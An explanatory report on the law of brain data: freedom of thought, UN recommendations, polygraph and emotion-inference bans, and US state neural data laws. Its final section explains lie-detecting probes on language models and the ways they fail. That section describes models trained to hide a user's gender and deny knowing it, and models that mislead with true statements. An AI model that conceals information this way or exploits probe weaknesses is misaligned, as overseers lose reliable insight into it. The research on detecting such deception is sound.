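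Sharma's case shows why the legal basis of the ruling matters. A rule against self-incrimination would protect her from a forced test even if BEOS worked perfectly. If she took the test willingly, the rule would not help her, and her best objection would be that the test is unreliable.

### Why it matters whether a scan interferes with privacy or thought

Human rights law allows states to interfere with privacy when that is necessary and proportionate. It allows no such exception for the inner part of freedom of thought, which lawyers call the *forum internum*. In a speech summarised in the Open Knowledge Foundation's *The future of freedom of thought* (2026), Alegre explains that states may limit how people express their thoughts or act on them, but not what happens purely inside their heads.

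Suppose the police believe a suspect knows where a bomb is, and they want to record his brain activity while they show him a map. If the recording affects only his privacy, a judge can weigh that intrusion against the lives at risk. If it interferes with the *forum internum*, the inner freedom of thought that human rights law protects absolutely, the police may not make the recording even to save hundreds of people.

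The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024) supports a broad reading of the absolute right to freedom of thought. The committee bases the right on Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and says that the right allows no interference and includes a right not to reveal one's thoughts.

The committee is less strict when it discusses existing neurotechnology. It says the technology cannot reveal "actual" thoughts but can support inferences about a person's intentions or predispositions. It says the technology should be used only with adequate security, safety measures and regulation because these inferences are sensitive. Such conditions usually apply to rights that states may limit, whereas safeguards could not make compelled inference lawful if it interfered with an absolute right.

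It seems more sensible to judge whether a brain measurement violates the right not to reveal one's thoughts by asking whether the state is forcing a person to disclose what is in his mind, whatever the statistical method. The committee might instead decide that an inference falls short of revealing a thought. But every decoder makes inferences, however accurate it becomes, so no brain measurement would ever violate the right on that reading.

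The broad reading is also a problem because courts could hardly work without learning what people think. Jurors decide whether a defendant meant to kill, which Shen counts as a form of mind reading. This is compatible with an absolute right, because jurors work from what the defendant did and don't force him to reveal anything. But the law can order witnesses to search their memories and report what they find, so if all compelled disclosure of mental content violates freedom of thought, an ordinary subpoena to testify does too.

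One answer is that the absolute right protects opinions, convictions and private reflection, but not a witness's knowledge of facts about the world, such as the colour of a car. The right would then not cover the bomb suspect's knowledge of a location, or the recognition of a fuel can. This narrower reading fits the 2020 argument by Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues that privacy law might permit some compelled brain tests. The suspect could still rely on the right against self-incrimination, which Ligthart and Istace later said rules out forced recognition tests. But a witness who isn't a suspect might have only her right to privacy.

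The Advisory Committee's argument is stronger when it discusses punishment. It warns that states could penalise people for unexpressed intentions, or make pre-emptive decisions against them, particularly in counter-terrorism. It also criticises the national security and law enforcement exceptions in newer AI rules, including the European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention, because they may leave people least protected from the agencies most likely to want to know their intentions.

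### The UN Secretary-General's report

In August 2026, António Guterres completed *Human rights in the administration of justice*, a report on neurotechnology that the General Assembly had requested in December 2024. His previous report in the series had only a short section on the subject. According to allAfrica, the UN official Claudia Fuentes Julio presented the new report to the assembly's Third Committee in October.

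Guterres recommends that states prohibit the compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in the justice system. According to Inside BCI, the prohibited uses would include brain-based lie detection, predictions about people, decoders that purportedly read thoughts, intentions or memories, and devices that alter brain activity. He would also bar courts from using neural data obtained through torture or ill-treatment, or in violation of freedom of thought and opinion.

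Guterres would allow some brain tests in criminal cases, but only if the person's consent is free, informed, explicit and revocable, and she has access to an independent lawyer of her own choosing. Because prisons and police stations put people under pressure, he wants courts to hold any claimed consent to the highest evidentiary standard. These conditions go further than India's requirement of consent before a magistrate. For instance, a suspect could withdraw her consent halfway through a recording.

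Guterres also wants independent scientists to review the evidence before a court admits it. They would check whether the method is valid and reliable, what its limitations are, and whether it suits the people and setting concerned. This conflicts with Schauer's argument that an innocent defendant might deserve to rely on a test too weak for the prosecution to use. Guterres's rule would protect defendants from bad brain evidence, but it could also stop some of them from using weak evidence in their favour. The rule still seems reasonable, because a guilty defendant could easily take a poor test several times and present only the result he liked.

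The report also draws on both privacy law and freedom of thought, the two legal approaches that the Advisory Committee had trouble combining. It uses the language of privacy law when it asks states to treat neural data as highly sensitive personal data and to limit its collection, sale, storage and reuse. It also proposes excluding evidence that violates freedom of thought, but the effect of that rule depends on what the freedom covers. On the broad reading, courts would have to exclude every compelled test of what someone knows. On the narrow reading, they might exclude only tests that revealed beliefs or private reflections, though the separate prohibition on coercion would still apply to other tests.

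None of the recommendations binds governments, and Guterres set no deadline for adopting them. Other international work leaves more room for police and courts to use the technology. The Geneva Academy's *Neurotechnologies Impacts on Civil Criminal Justice Systems* (2026) argues that neurotechnology can help make legal proceedings more accurate and fair if courts attend to scientific validity, ethics and constitutional safeguards. INTERPOL and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime have asked the public for submissions on the opportunities and risks for law enforcement.

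### The call for a new General Comment

Alegre (2022), in *Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum*, wants the UN Human Rights Committee to say what freedom of thought means when technology can gather evidence about the mind. The committee monitors how states comply with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and publishes interpretations of the treaty called General Comments. Its last General Comment on freedom of thought dates from 1993. The right received little separate attention for decades afterwards, and Alegre notes that no UN special rapporteur devoted a report to it until 2021.

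She hopes a new General Comment would set limits on collecting and using brain data, identify unacceptable uses, and separate legitimate technology from manipulation. This fits her objection to inventing neurorights, because the committee would be interpreting a right that states have already accepted. Judges and lawyers could cite the comment even though it is not a court judgment, and it might come sooner than a suitable test case.

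The comment would be difficult to draft because the committee would have to say whether a memory or an involuntary response counts as a thought, and whether a false inference can violate freedom of thought. Repeating that the right is absolute would not help a judge decide whether the fuel-can test violates it. Alegre is concerned about both true and false inferences, but rules on fair trials and reliable evidence may suit false ones better than an absolute right to keep thoughts private.

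A suspect would also need a way to enforce the right before the recording took place, because a court that excludes a recording from trial can't make investigators forget what they learned from it. In *Habeas Cogitationem*, Muñoz and Marinaro (2025) propose a writ for this purpose, named after habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention.

### Questions no court has settled

No American court appears to have decided whether the police may force a brain test on a suspect to find out what he knows. Even a clear ruling against forced testing would leave several related questions open.

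One concerns recordings that already exist. The warehouse suspect may have worn a meditation headband on the night of the fire, and its manufacturer may still have the data. Guterres warns in his report that governments could obtain such recordings or introduce them in court. The suspect's Fifth Amendment claim would be weaker than in the fuel-can case, because nobody compelled him to make the recording. His lawyer would probably have to argue that obtaining it was an unreasonable search, and the prosecution might reply that he had already shared the data with the company.

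Courts may also have to decide what investigators can do with the results of a forced test if a jury never sees them. If the suspect's brain responds to a photograph of a lake and the police then find a fuel can in the water, excluding the EEG would help him little unless the court also excluded the can.

It is equally uncertain how much pressure makes a voluntary test compulsory. A prosecutor might offer to drop a charge if the suspect passes. The suspect could refuse, but might then spend months in jail. Guterres wants courts to examine such consent closely but does not say which offers would make it invalid.

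The protections may also be weaker in decisions that are not about guilt. Shen notes that judges and prosecutors can already initiate examinations of a defendant's competence to stand trial, which sometimes include neuroimaging. He adds that the constitutional protections may not apply in the same way to parole. A parole board has to predict what a prisoner will do if released. Even if his silence at trial was not held against him, the board may hold a refusal to be scanned against him, as the New York City Bar committee feared would happen to confined sex offenders.

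## What employers, schools and companies may do with brain data

The Fifth Amendment limits only the government, so it doesn't protect someone whose private employer wants to measure her brain. She has to rely on employment, privacy and AI law.

Suppose an insurance company gives its claims handlers earbuds that record EEG from inside the ear. The vendor's software turns each recording into an attention score between 0 and 100. The company buys the weekly scores and withholds bonuses from the lowest-scoring tenth. Verdict reports that companies already build such sensors into earbuds, hard hats and caps for use at work. The law could regulate the recording of the signal, the inference of attention from it, or the company's use of the score. Most existing rules cover only one or two of these steps.

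### The American ban on lie detectors at work

The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (U.S. Code) forbids most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that a worker or job applicant take a lie detector test. These employers also may not ask about or use the results of such a test, or punish anyone for refusing to take one.

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act doesn't mention brain scans, but its ban on lie detectors very probably covers fMRI lie tests for employees. The Act's definition of a lie detector lists the polygraph, the voice stress analyser, a few other instruments and "any other similar device (whether mechanical or electrical)" used to produce a diagnostic opinion about someone's honesty. The definition doesn't distinguish between parts of the nervous system, although No Lie MRI told prospective corporate clients that the law covered only tests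 of the autonomic nervous system, which controls sweating and heart rate, and so did not apply to its scans. A vendor could still argue that a scanner isn't "similar" to a polygraph, but a voice stress analyser also works differently from a polygraph and is listed with it because they share a purpose.

An EEG recognition test is a harder case. A vendor could say that the test has nothing to do with honesty, because the examiner gives an opinion on whether an employee recognises something, such as a missing laptop. But if the employee has denied ever seeing the laptop, her manager wants the result to find out whether she lied.

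Brain tests may face a stricter rule than polygraphs. Under US federal regulations, only polygraphs qualify for the Employee Polygraph Protection Act's limited exceptions, such as some tests during an ongoing investigation. An instrument counts as a polygraph only if it records changes in the heart and blood vessels, breathing and skin, so an employer who may ask for a polygraph after a theft couldn't use an EEG instead. The regulations also forbid an employer to leave a polygraph in the interview room to frighten someone into confessing, even if nobody plans to switch it on. If the police test an employee, her employer can give her time off for the test but may not receive the result.

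The Act exempts federal, state and local government employers, and it doesn't cover written honesty questionnaires or handwriting analysis. It also doesn't stop the insurance company from buying attention scores, because those scores aren't used to judge honesty. But it would apply if the company used the same recordings to check whether someone had lied about being ill, since the definition depends on what people use the device for.

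### The European ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies both to companies that sell these systems and to those that use them, and it makes no exception for workers who consent.

The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools covers only inferences from biometric data, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines include EEG in their examples of such data, along with heartbeat, eye tracking and typing rhythm. However, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data more narrowly, as data that make it possible to identify someone uniquely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines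 under EU AI Act* points out that, according to the AI Act's preamble, biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court applied that strictly, the ban might not cover a headband that detected anger but couldn't tell one wearer from another. The Commission's reading makes more sense, since a worker whose employer monitors her moods is no better off if her brainwaves can't identify her. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

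It is also debatable whether attention is an emotion. The Act includes happiness, anger and shame among its examples, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The Commission interprets the term broadly, and considers it unlawful for a school to infer students' "interest and attention" or for an employer to measure boredom. On that reading, the insurance company may not use the earbud scores and the vendor may not sell a system to produce them. If the staff worked with dangerous machines or chemicals, their employer could monitor lapses of concentration, but couldn't use the data to assess their performance. The ban doesn't cover fatigue monitors for drivers and pilots.

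The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly:

- Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't monitor its staff's emotions to prevent theft or fraud.
- Therapeutic use requires a certified medical device, and screening staff for burnout or depression doesn't qualify.
- An employer must consider less intrusive methods first.
- Emotion recognition for personal training is acceptable if the results don't reach the people who decide on promotions and can't affect the job in any other way.

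An earbud that showed each claims handler her own score, and showed it to nobody else, might therefore be lawful.

In education, the ban extends to admissions tests. A university may track a student's eyes during an online exam to see whether she is looking at notes, but may not use the same software to detect whether she is anxious. She may choose to use a language app at home that detects her emotions, but her university may not require it.

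The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the ban may not cover intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign, because the article mentions only emotions. The Commission's guidelines include intentions in the ban, and so does the Dutch data protection authority. This broader interpretation would help a job applicant whose scan supposedly shows an intention to steal.

The Act separately prohibits systems that sort individuals by biometric data to infer their political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, among other things. This prohibition applies everywhere, not only at work and in education. Farahany's imagined employer, who learns from workers' synchronised brainwaves that they are organising, would probably violate it. By contrast, a shop may use a system that infers its customers' emotions, although the Act classes such systems as high-risk and imposes requirements on them.

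### Four state laws about neural data

American states have mostly regulated the collection and sharing of the signal. Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut each added neural data to an existing privacy statute. Mondaq compares the four laws, and their main differences are these:

| State | In force | Nerves covered | Information inferred from non-neural data | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
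| Colorado | August 2024 | Central and peripheral | No explicit exclusion | Opt-in consent |
| California | January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excluded | Notice and a limited right to opt out |
| Montana | October 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excluded | Opt-in consent, with separate consent for sale and other uses |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central only | No explicit exclusion | Opt-in consent |

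The date for Connecticut comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*. Mondaq gives July 2025.

California's legal definition of neural data covers measurements of both the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nerves, which run to the limbs, organs and skin. Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. Data from a wristband that picks up nerve signals in the forearm could therefore count as neural data in California but not in Connecticut, while data from an EEG earbud counts in both states.

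Some software infers mental states from non-neural measurements, such as heart rate. California's definition of neural data excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, and Montana's excludes the physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation and breathing rate. A mood score from an ordinary fitness watch is therefore unlikely to be neural data in either state, though California may protect it as biometric information. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* reports that some newer bills include inferences from behaviour while others exclude them.

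Software can also infer a mental state from the neural recording itself, as the earbuds do. California's exclusion doesn't mention these inferences, which suggests that the attention score gets the same protection as the EEG behind it. In Colorado or Connecticut, a vendor might argue that only the waveform comes from measuring the nervous system and that its software generated the score. Leaving the score unprotected would be odd, because the waveform means little to an employer, who could use the score to deny someone a bonus.

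Whom each law covers matters more to the claims handlers. Colorado added neural data to a category defined as data used, or intended for use, to identify people. According to Mondaq, it is unsettled whether the law covers other uses, so it may not cover the claims handlers' scores, which the insurance company doesn't need in order to identify them. Montana put its rules into a genetic privacy law, which binds only organisations that sell genetic tests to consumers or handle genetic data. A vendor covered by that law would need the claims handlers' separate, express consent before passing neural data to their employer, but a vendor that does no genetic work may have no obligations to them under it.

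California's law is the only one of the four that Mondaq expressly describes as protecting employees. *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026) reports that the state legislature passed the amendment without a dissenting vote. The company must notify a claims handler in California when the earbuds collect her data, and she can opt out of uses other than providing the goods or services she requested. That test suits a shopper better than an employee, since the claims handler never requested the earbuds. As Mondaq describes them, none of the four laws would forbid the company to withhold her bonus over a low score if it had met its duties of notice and consent.

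By July 2026, Vermont had become the fifth state with such a law, and Delaware's legislature had passed a bill that still needed the governor's signature, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* noted that some 2026 proposals in Illinois and Vermont would let individuals sue companies. In California, companies, unions and lawmakers were arguing in August over further rules on how employers may use data from brain sensors, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

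### The MIND Act and other federal proposals

In September 2025, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to study neural data. The study itself would not prohibit the sale of attention scores. The Machine Herald (2026), a website that publishes AI-written news, still described the act as a proposal in April 2026, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it since.

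For now, federal protection depends largely on the FTC's general powers. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the commission can act against unfair or deceptive ways of collecting, using or sharing neural data. But it has to make its case separately each time, and it doesn't regulate medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration oversees. If the earbud vendor promised wearers that employers would never see their scores and then sold them the scores, the FTC could call that deceptive. A vendor that disclosed the sale to everyone would be harder to challenge.

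Another bill, the SECURE Data Act, would replace state data privacy laws with one national standard that only officials could enforce (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). House Republicans introduced it in April 2026. It would give people rights to see and delete their data, but Californians might lose the neural data rules that currently cover them at work.

### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv ruling

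Chile has protected brain activity in its constitution since 2021. TrustArc's *Neurotechnology privacy* cites the 2023 ruling in *Girardi v. Emotiv* as proof that mental privacy law can be enforced. Girardi got his recordings deleted without proving that anyone had decoded a thought. A Chilean claims handler could therefore ask for deletion too if the vendor of her EEG earbuds stored her recordings for purposes she hadn't approved.

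She would have a harder case against her employer, which never had the recordings and bought only a score that software calculated from them. A court would have to decide whether protection for brain data extends to such a score. The court in *Girardi* didn't decide this, because the dispute was only about the recordings.

### What UNESCO recommends

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in Samarkand in November 2025. It offers guidance for national policy but does not bind governments, according to Lennon's *Mind over machine*. It covers more kinds of data than the American laws do. ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive. What Does It Mean For India?* (2026) reports that it calls for heightened protection both for neural data and for other data that could support inferences about mental states. A mood score from a heart-rate sensor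 could therefore qualify, although California and Montana leave such scores out of their definitions of neural data.

CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that UNESCO wants governments to prevent misuse of neurotechnology in employment and wants its use at work to be voluntary. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* adds that employers should respect workers' rights, and that neurotechnology in education should not aim solely at better academic results. The insurance company would struggle to call its earbuds voluntary while it bases bonuses on the scores. But a worker couldn't sue it for ignoring UNESCO's advice unless her country had made that advice law.

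ETV Bharat argues that consent to a recording shouldn't count as consent to every later inference from it. Someone might let an earbud record her EEG for its advertised function. Software might then label her distracted, and a second program might label her unsuitable for her job. She agreed to the recording but may never have imagined either label. UNESCO's recommendation changed little in India at first. Two days after its adoption, the Indian government issued data protection rules that treat personal data as one broad category and have no special provision for neural data or mental-state inferences.

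The EBRAINS guide says neurotechnology should have privacy built in from the start and collect only the data a service needs. By that standard, a headset that helps a pupil speak could record the signals it needs for speech, but shouldn't collect extra data to give her teacher a daily attention score.

### Advice from a citizens' jury and two expert bodies

The 20 British jurors who deliberated on neurotechnology in 2026 doubted that consent means much at work or school. According to Mondaq, they worried that employees and students might be unable to withdraw it because employers and teachers have power over them. The jurors generally favoured opt-in consent, but also wanted technical limits that don't depend on consent, such as keeping the data on the device. They strongly opposed using brain data to target advertising. A jury of 20 is too small to represent the country, but its concern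 about consent is a serious problem for laws like Connecticut's. Extending those laws to employees would help little if employees couldn't safely refuse.

British law doesn't automatically put brain data in the special category that gets extra protection, but a 2025 statute lets ministers add it. The UK regulator aims to consult the public in early 2027 on guidance for neural data, according to LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*.

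LaCasse's article covers an October 2026 paper in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) studied 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. The companies generally treated inferred data, such as an AI model's conclusion about someone's emotions, as separate from physiological recordings. The state laws handle this distinction unevenly.

The OECD recommends clearer rules on how to classify neural data and on which company is responsible for it. In the earbud case, this would mean deciding whether the vendor or the insurer must answer a worker who disputes her score. Christina Michelakaki, an OECD analyst, said one set of rules for every use was unlikely to work because companies collect and profit from the data in such different ways. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, would instead treat neural data and inferences from them as sensitive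 from the start. He was struck that the 16 companies reported dealing with medical device regulators but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. An advantage of his approach is that a company would know its duties before deciding what to do with the data.

The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, thinks even this is too narrow. Its September 2026 statement, published as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, covers the whole system of devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices that collect and reuse neural data. The group worries about systems that infer a hidden mental state, adapt to it and then influence the person in a continuous loop. It admits that many of these abilities are unevenly developed, and wants governments to weigh what the technology can do now and what it may plausibly do later.

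The earbuds example gives some support to this view. The vendor could train a model on the claims handlers' recordings and then sell it to a company with no connection to them. Deleting one worker's EEG would not remove its effect on the trained model. Still, a labour inspector would need something more definite than a systemic approach to order the insurer to stop.

### Gaps that remain

Protecting a type of data doesn't settle what a company may do with it. DWW's *Beyond Classification* reports that privacy experts have long criticised neurotechnology laws for concentrating on which data to protect. The storage company that rejects an applicant over a brain pattern it associates with arson would probably not violate the American lie detector law, because it isn't testing her honesty. State neural data laws might at most require her consent, which she will probably give if she wants the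 job. The EU's AI Act goes further. Besides the emotion ban, it prohibits AI systems that predict crime based solely on a person's profile or personality traits, though the storage company might reply that a brain pattern is neither.

A vendor may also avoid a rule by renaming its product. The European Commission anticipated one version of this, so a company can't escape the emotion ban by saying that its software detects an angry "attitude". Fatigue is a bigger loophole because the Act excludes it outright. The earbud vendor could sell the insurer a "tiredness" score that fell whenever someone's mind wandered. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the line between emotions and physical states such as fatigue is thin. A regulator would have to test the software to find out what the score measured.

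The insurer could analyse its employees' emails instead of using the earbuds. The European ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from the content of written text, and the American lie detector law doesn't cover written honesty tests. The neural data laws of California and Montana exclude conclusions drawn from non-neural sources. Horiuchi's source-neutral rule would prevent this substitution, and Muñoz's proposal in The Transmitter would address it by regulating uses.

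The 1988 Act exempts government employers, so American public employees have less protection from lie tests than the insurer's staff do. The Act would not stop the agency in the spy-screening example from giving all 10,000 employees a brain-based lie test. Some states limit such tests of public employees, but state limits can't bind a federal agency. The UN Secretary-General's proposed ban wouldn't obviously help either, since it concerns the justice system and these employees aren't suspected of a crime.

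## What probes of an AI model's activations can show

Researchers are also building lie detectors for AI models, and they get far better recordings than an examiner with an EEG cap. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can save all of these activations. Researchers then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as whether the model's answer is a lie.

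### A probe with two numbers

Real activation lists contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose a researcher records these activations while a model gives two honest answers and tells two lies:

| Answer | First number | Second number | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | honest |
| B | 1 | 4 | honest |
| C | 3 | 1 | lie |
| D | 5 | 1 | lie |

One simple way to train a linear probe is to average each group and subtract. The honest answers average (1, 3) and the lies average (4, 1), so the weight vector is (3, −2). Halfway between the averages, at (2.5, 2), the weighted sum is 3.5. Subtracting that constant puts the boundary between the groups at zero:

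Score = 3 × first number − 2 × second number − 3.5

The honest answers score −4.5 and −8.5, and the lies score 3.5 and 9.5. A new answer with activations (3, 2) scores 1.5, which is above the threshold of 0, so the probe labels it a lie. If the researcher wants fewer false alarms, she can raise the threshold to 2, and the probe will label the same answer honest.

Many published probes use logistic regression instead, which adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. It also converts each score into a number between 0 and 1, so a score of 1.5 becomes 0.82. That number estimates how likely the label is to be "lie" and doesn't measure the AI model's confidence in anything.

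### Replaying and altering a model

A probe uses the same formula as the decoder did for the striped patches, with activations in place of voxels. Researchers have to test a probe, like a decoder, on examples they didn't use to train it.

The recordings are much better than brain scans, though. A voxel gives a delayed, indirect reading of a great many cells, while an activation is the number that the next layer uses. Data is also easier to collect. Horikawa's volunteers watched about 2,200 video clips, while the largest training set for a probe evaluated in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) contains 129,776 responses. Models can still come to evade such detectors, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) recommends combining such a readout with other checks.

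A researcher can also change one word of the text, rerun the model, and see which activations change, without the first run affecting the second. Repeating the test with the same text adds no information, because the same input produces the same activations and the probe repeats any mistake.

Her biggest advantage is that she can alter activations while the model is running. Suppose the answer with activations (3, 2) was false. She changes the first number to 1, which lowers the score to −4.5, and lets the remaining layers run. If the model now answers truthfully, the first number helped cause the false answer. If the answer doesn't change, the probe may be detecting something the model doesn't use. She should also try an equally large change in a random direction, because a big enough disturbance can alter almost any answer. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) mentions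 an older technique that worked best when it pushed the model almost to incoherence. Doctors can stimulate a brain, but they can't rerun the same moment with one part of its activity replaced.

### The 2025 deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described a much-tested deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt it at the UK's AI Security Institute and call it the Apollo probe in *Did you lie?* (2026). The probe is trained on statements of fact combined with instructions to be either honest or deceptive, and it learns to tell the two conditions apart from the activations at one layer. It scores a new answer by averaging the scores of its tokens. The threshold for classifying an answer as deceptive is meant to flag only 1 per cent of the model's answers to ordinary requests.

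Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers at that threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens across all the ordinary answers, although the probe judges each answer by its average token score. When they set the threshold using these averages, the same probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive answers in a role-play test, down from 96 per cent.

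When lies are rare, most of a probe's alarms will be false, as in screening for spies. If 100 of a model's 100,000 answers are lies, the corrected probe would flag about 73 of them along with 999 honest answers, so only about one alarm in 15 would be right. With the original detection rate of 96 per cent, about one in 11 would be right. Both figures assume that the false alarm rate stays at 1 per cent when the model gets more unusual requests, which may be optimistic.

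### What else a probe may be detecting

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples. Suppose the first activation in the two-activation model rises whenever the model plays a character, and both of the lies in the training set came from role-play. An honest answer given in character might then have activations (4, 3) and score 2.5, so the probe would classify it as a lie. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of error in their lie predictor for brain scans, which also responded to honest selfishness.

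In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities, then tested them on scientific facts. The probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

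Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It gives the probe pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", without saying which is true. If p and q are the probe's outputs for the two statements, training tries to minimise this penalty:

Penalty = (1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term makes the probe's outputs for two opposite statements add up to 1, as their probabilities should. The second pushes the two outputs apart, since the probe could otherwise output 0.5 for everything. Yet a probe that gave 0.97 to every sentence without "not" and 0.03 to every sentence with it would have a penalty of only 0.0009. The trained probe did nearly this at the model's last layer, where its outputs averaged 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was about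 55 per cent.

Later researchers added negated statements to the training data, but other confounds remain. In *Rift* (2026), every prompt for a lie used the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the prompts for honest answers were short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that its probe may have learned to recognise the template. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports nearly perfect scores that collapsed when the writing style changed. Training on varied styles restored the scores, even for styles that were not in the training data, so researchers can fix this kind of confound once they have thought of it.

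Von Klinski and colleagues looked for a less obvious confound, obedience. They told models to adopt personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, then asked factual questions that the persona would get wrong. At first, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed a neutral one, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt alone. They then placed both true and false answers after the same persona prompt. In another test, they told the model to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. They used the probe to compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

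The table gives results for the model Llama 3.3 70B. Each score shows how often the probe rates a true answer as more honest than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Probe and its training data | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Did-You-Lie: the model's reply when asked whether it lied | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
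| DolusChat: honest and dishonest replies to the same prompts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues: facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The Apollo probe's score of 0.17 means it usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more honest. The new probe's perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its score on the personas is better evidence, because its training data did not include them. Von Klinski and colleagues still expect to find more confounds. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on the brackets test and two similar ones, but 0.17 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

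### What counts as a lie

A probe's results also depend on how its makers define a lie. Suppose a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues would count this as a lie because it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and they warn that role-play may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a lie requires an instruction to deceive, and telling a model to be a flat-earther arguably isn't such an instruction. Probes trained on these definitions could classify the reply differently even if they all work as intended.

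The labels can be wrong even by the definition used to assign them. Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck one part of a widely used dataset of lies, in which the supposed lies were wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The model disagreed with 34 per cent of the "lie" labels, often because the official answer was doubtful, so a probe could be marked wrong for a correct classification.

Deception doesn't require a false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead people with statements that aren't false. There is no obvious reason why a probe trained to detect falsehood would flag them.

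### Lies that come from training

In most of these tests, a prompt asked the model to lie, much as experimenters tell volunteers to lie in fMRI studies. Operators would worry more about a model that had learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to conceal something. One behaved as though every user was a woman. When asked to translate a user's sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

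Such a model might only have learned to repeat a denial. To check, Cooney and colleagues read the reasoning it wrote before answering and gave it new tasks in which gender mattered but wasn't mentioned. The better of their two base models acted on the assumed gender in 78 per cent of these cases. This is fairly good evidence that the model used the information it denied having.

The Apollo probe did little better than guessing on these models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, was 0.85 for prompted lies but 0.52 for trained ones, where guessing would give 0.50. Balanced accuracy for the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the Apollo probe's problem was again the threshold, which had been set on ordinary answers and was in the wrong place. The probe still gave lies a higher deception score than honest answers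 about 75 per cent of the time.

A second AI model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82. It had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret. Probes still need to be compared with simpler methods. Anthropic found in 2025 that asking a model whether its own statements were true gave a ranking score of 0.82, compared with 0.88 for the best method Anthropic tried.

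Encouragingly, across 31 models of very different sizes, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. But Cooney and colleagues measured this only for prompted lies, and their 13 models trained to lie came from two closely related models, so it is unclear whether trained lies will also be easier to detect in more capable models.

### Readouts in words

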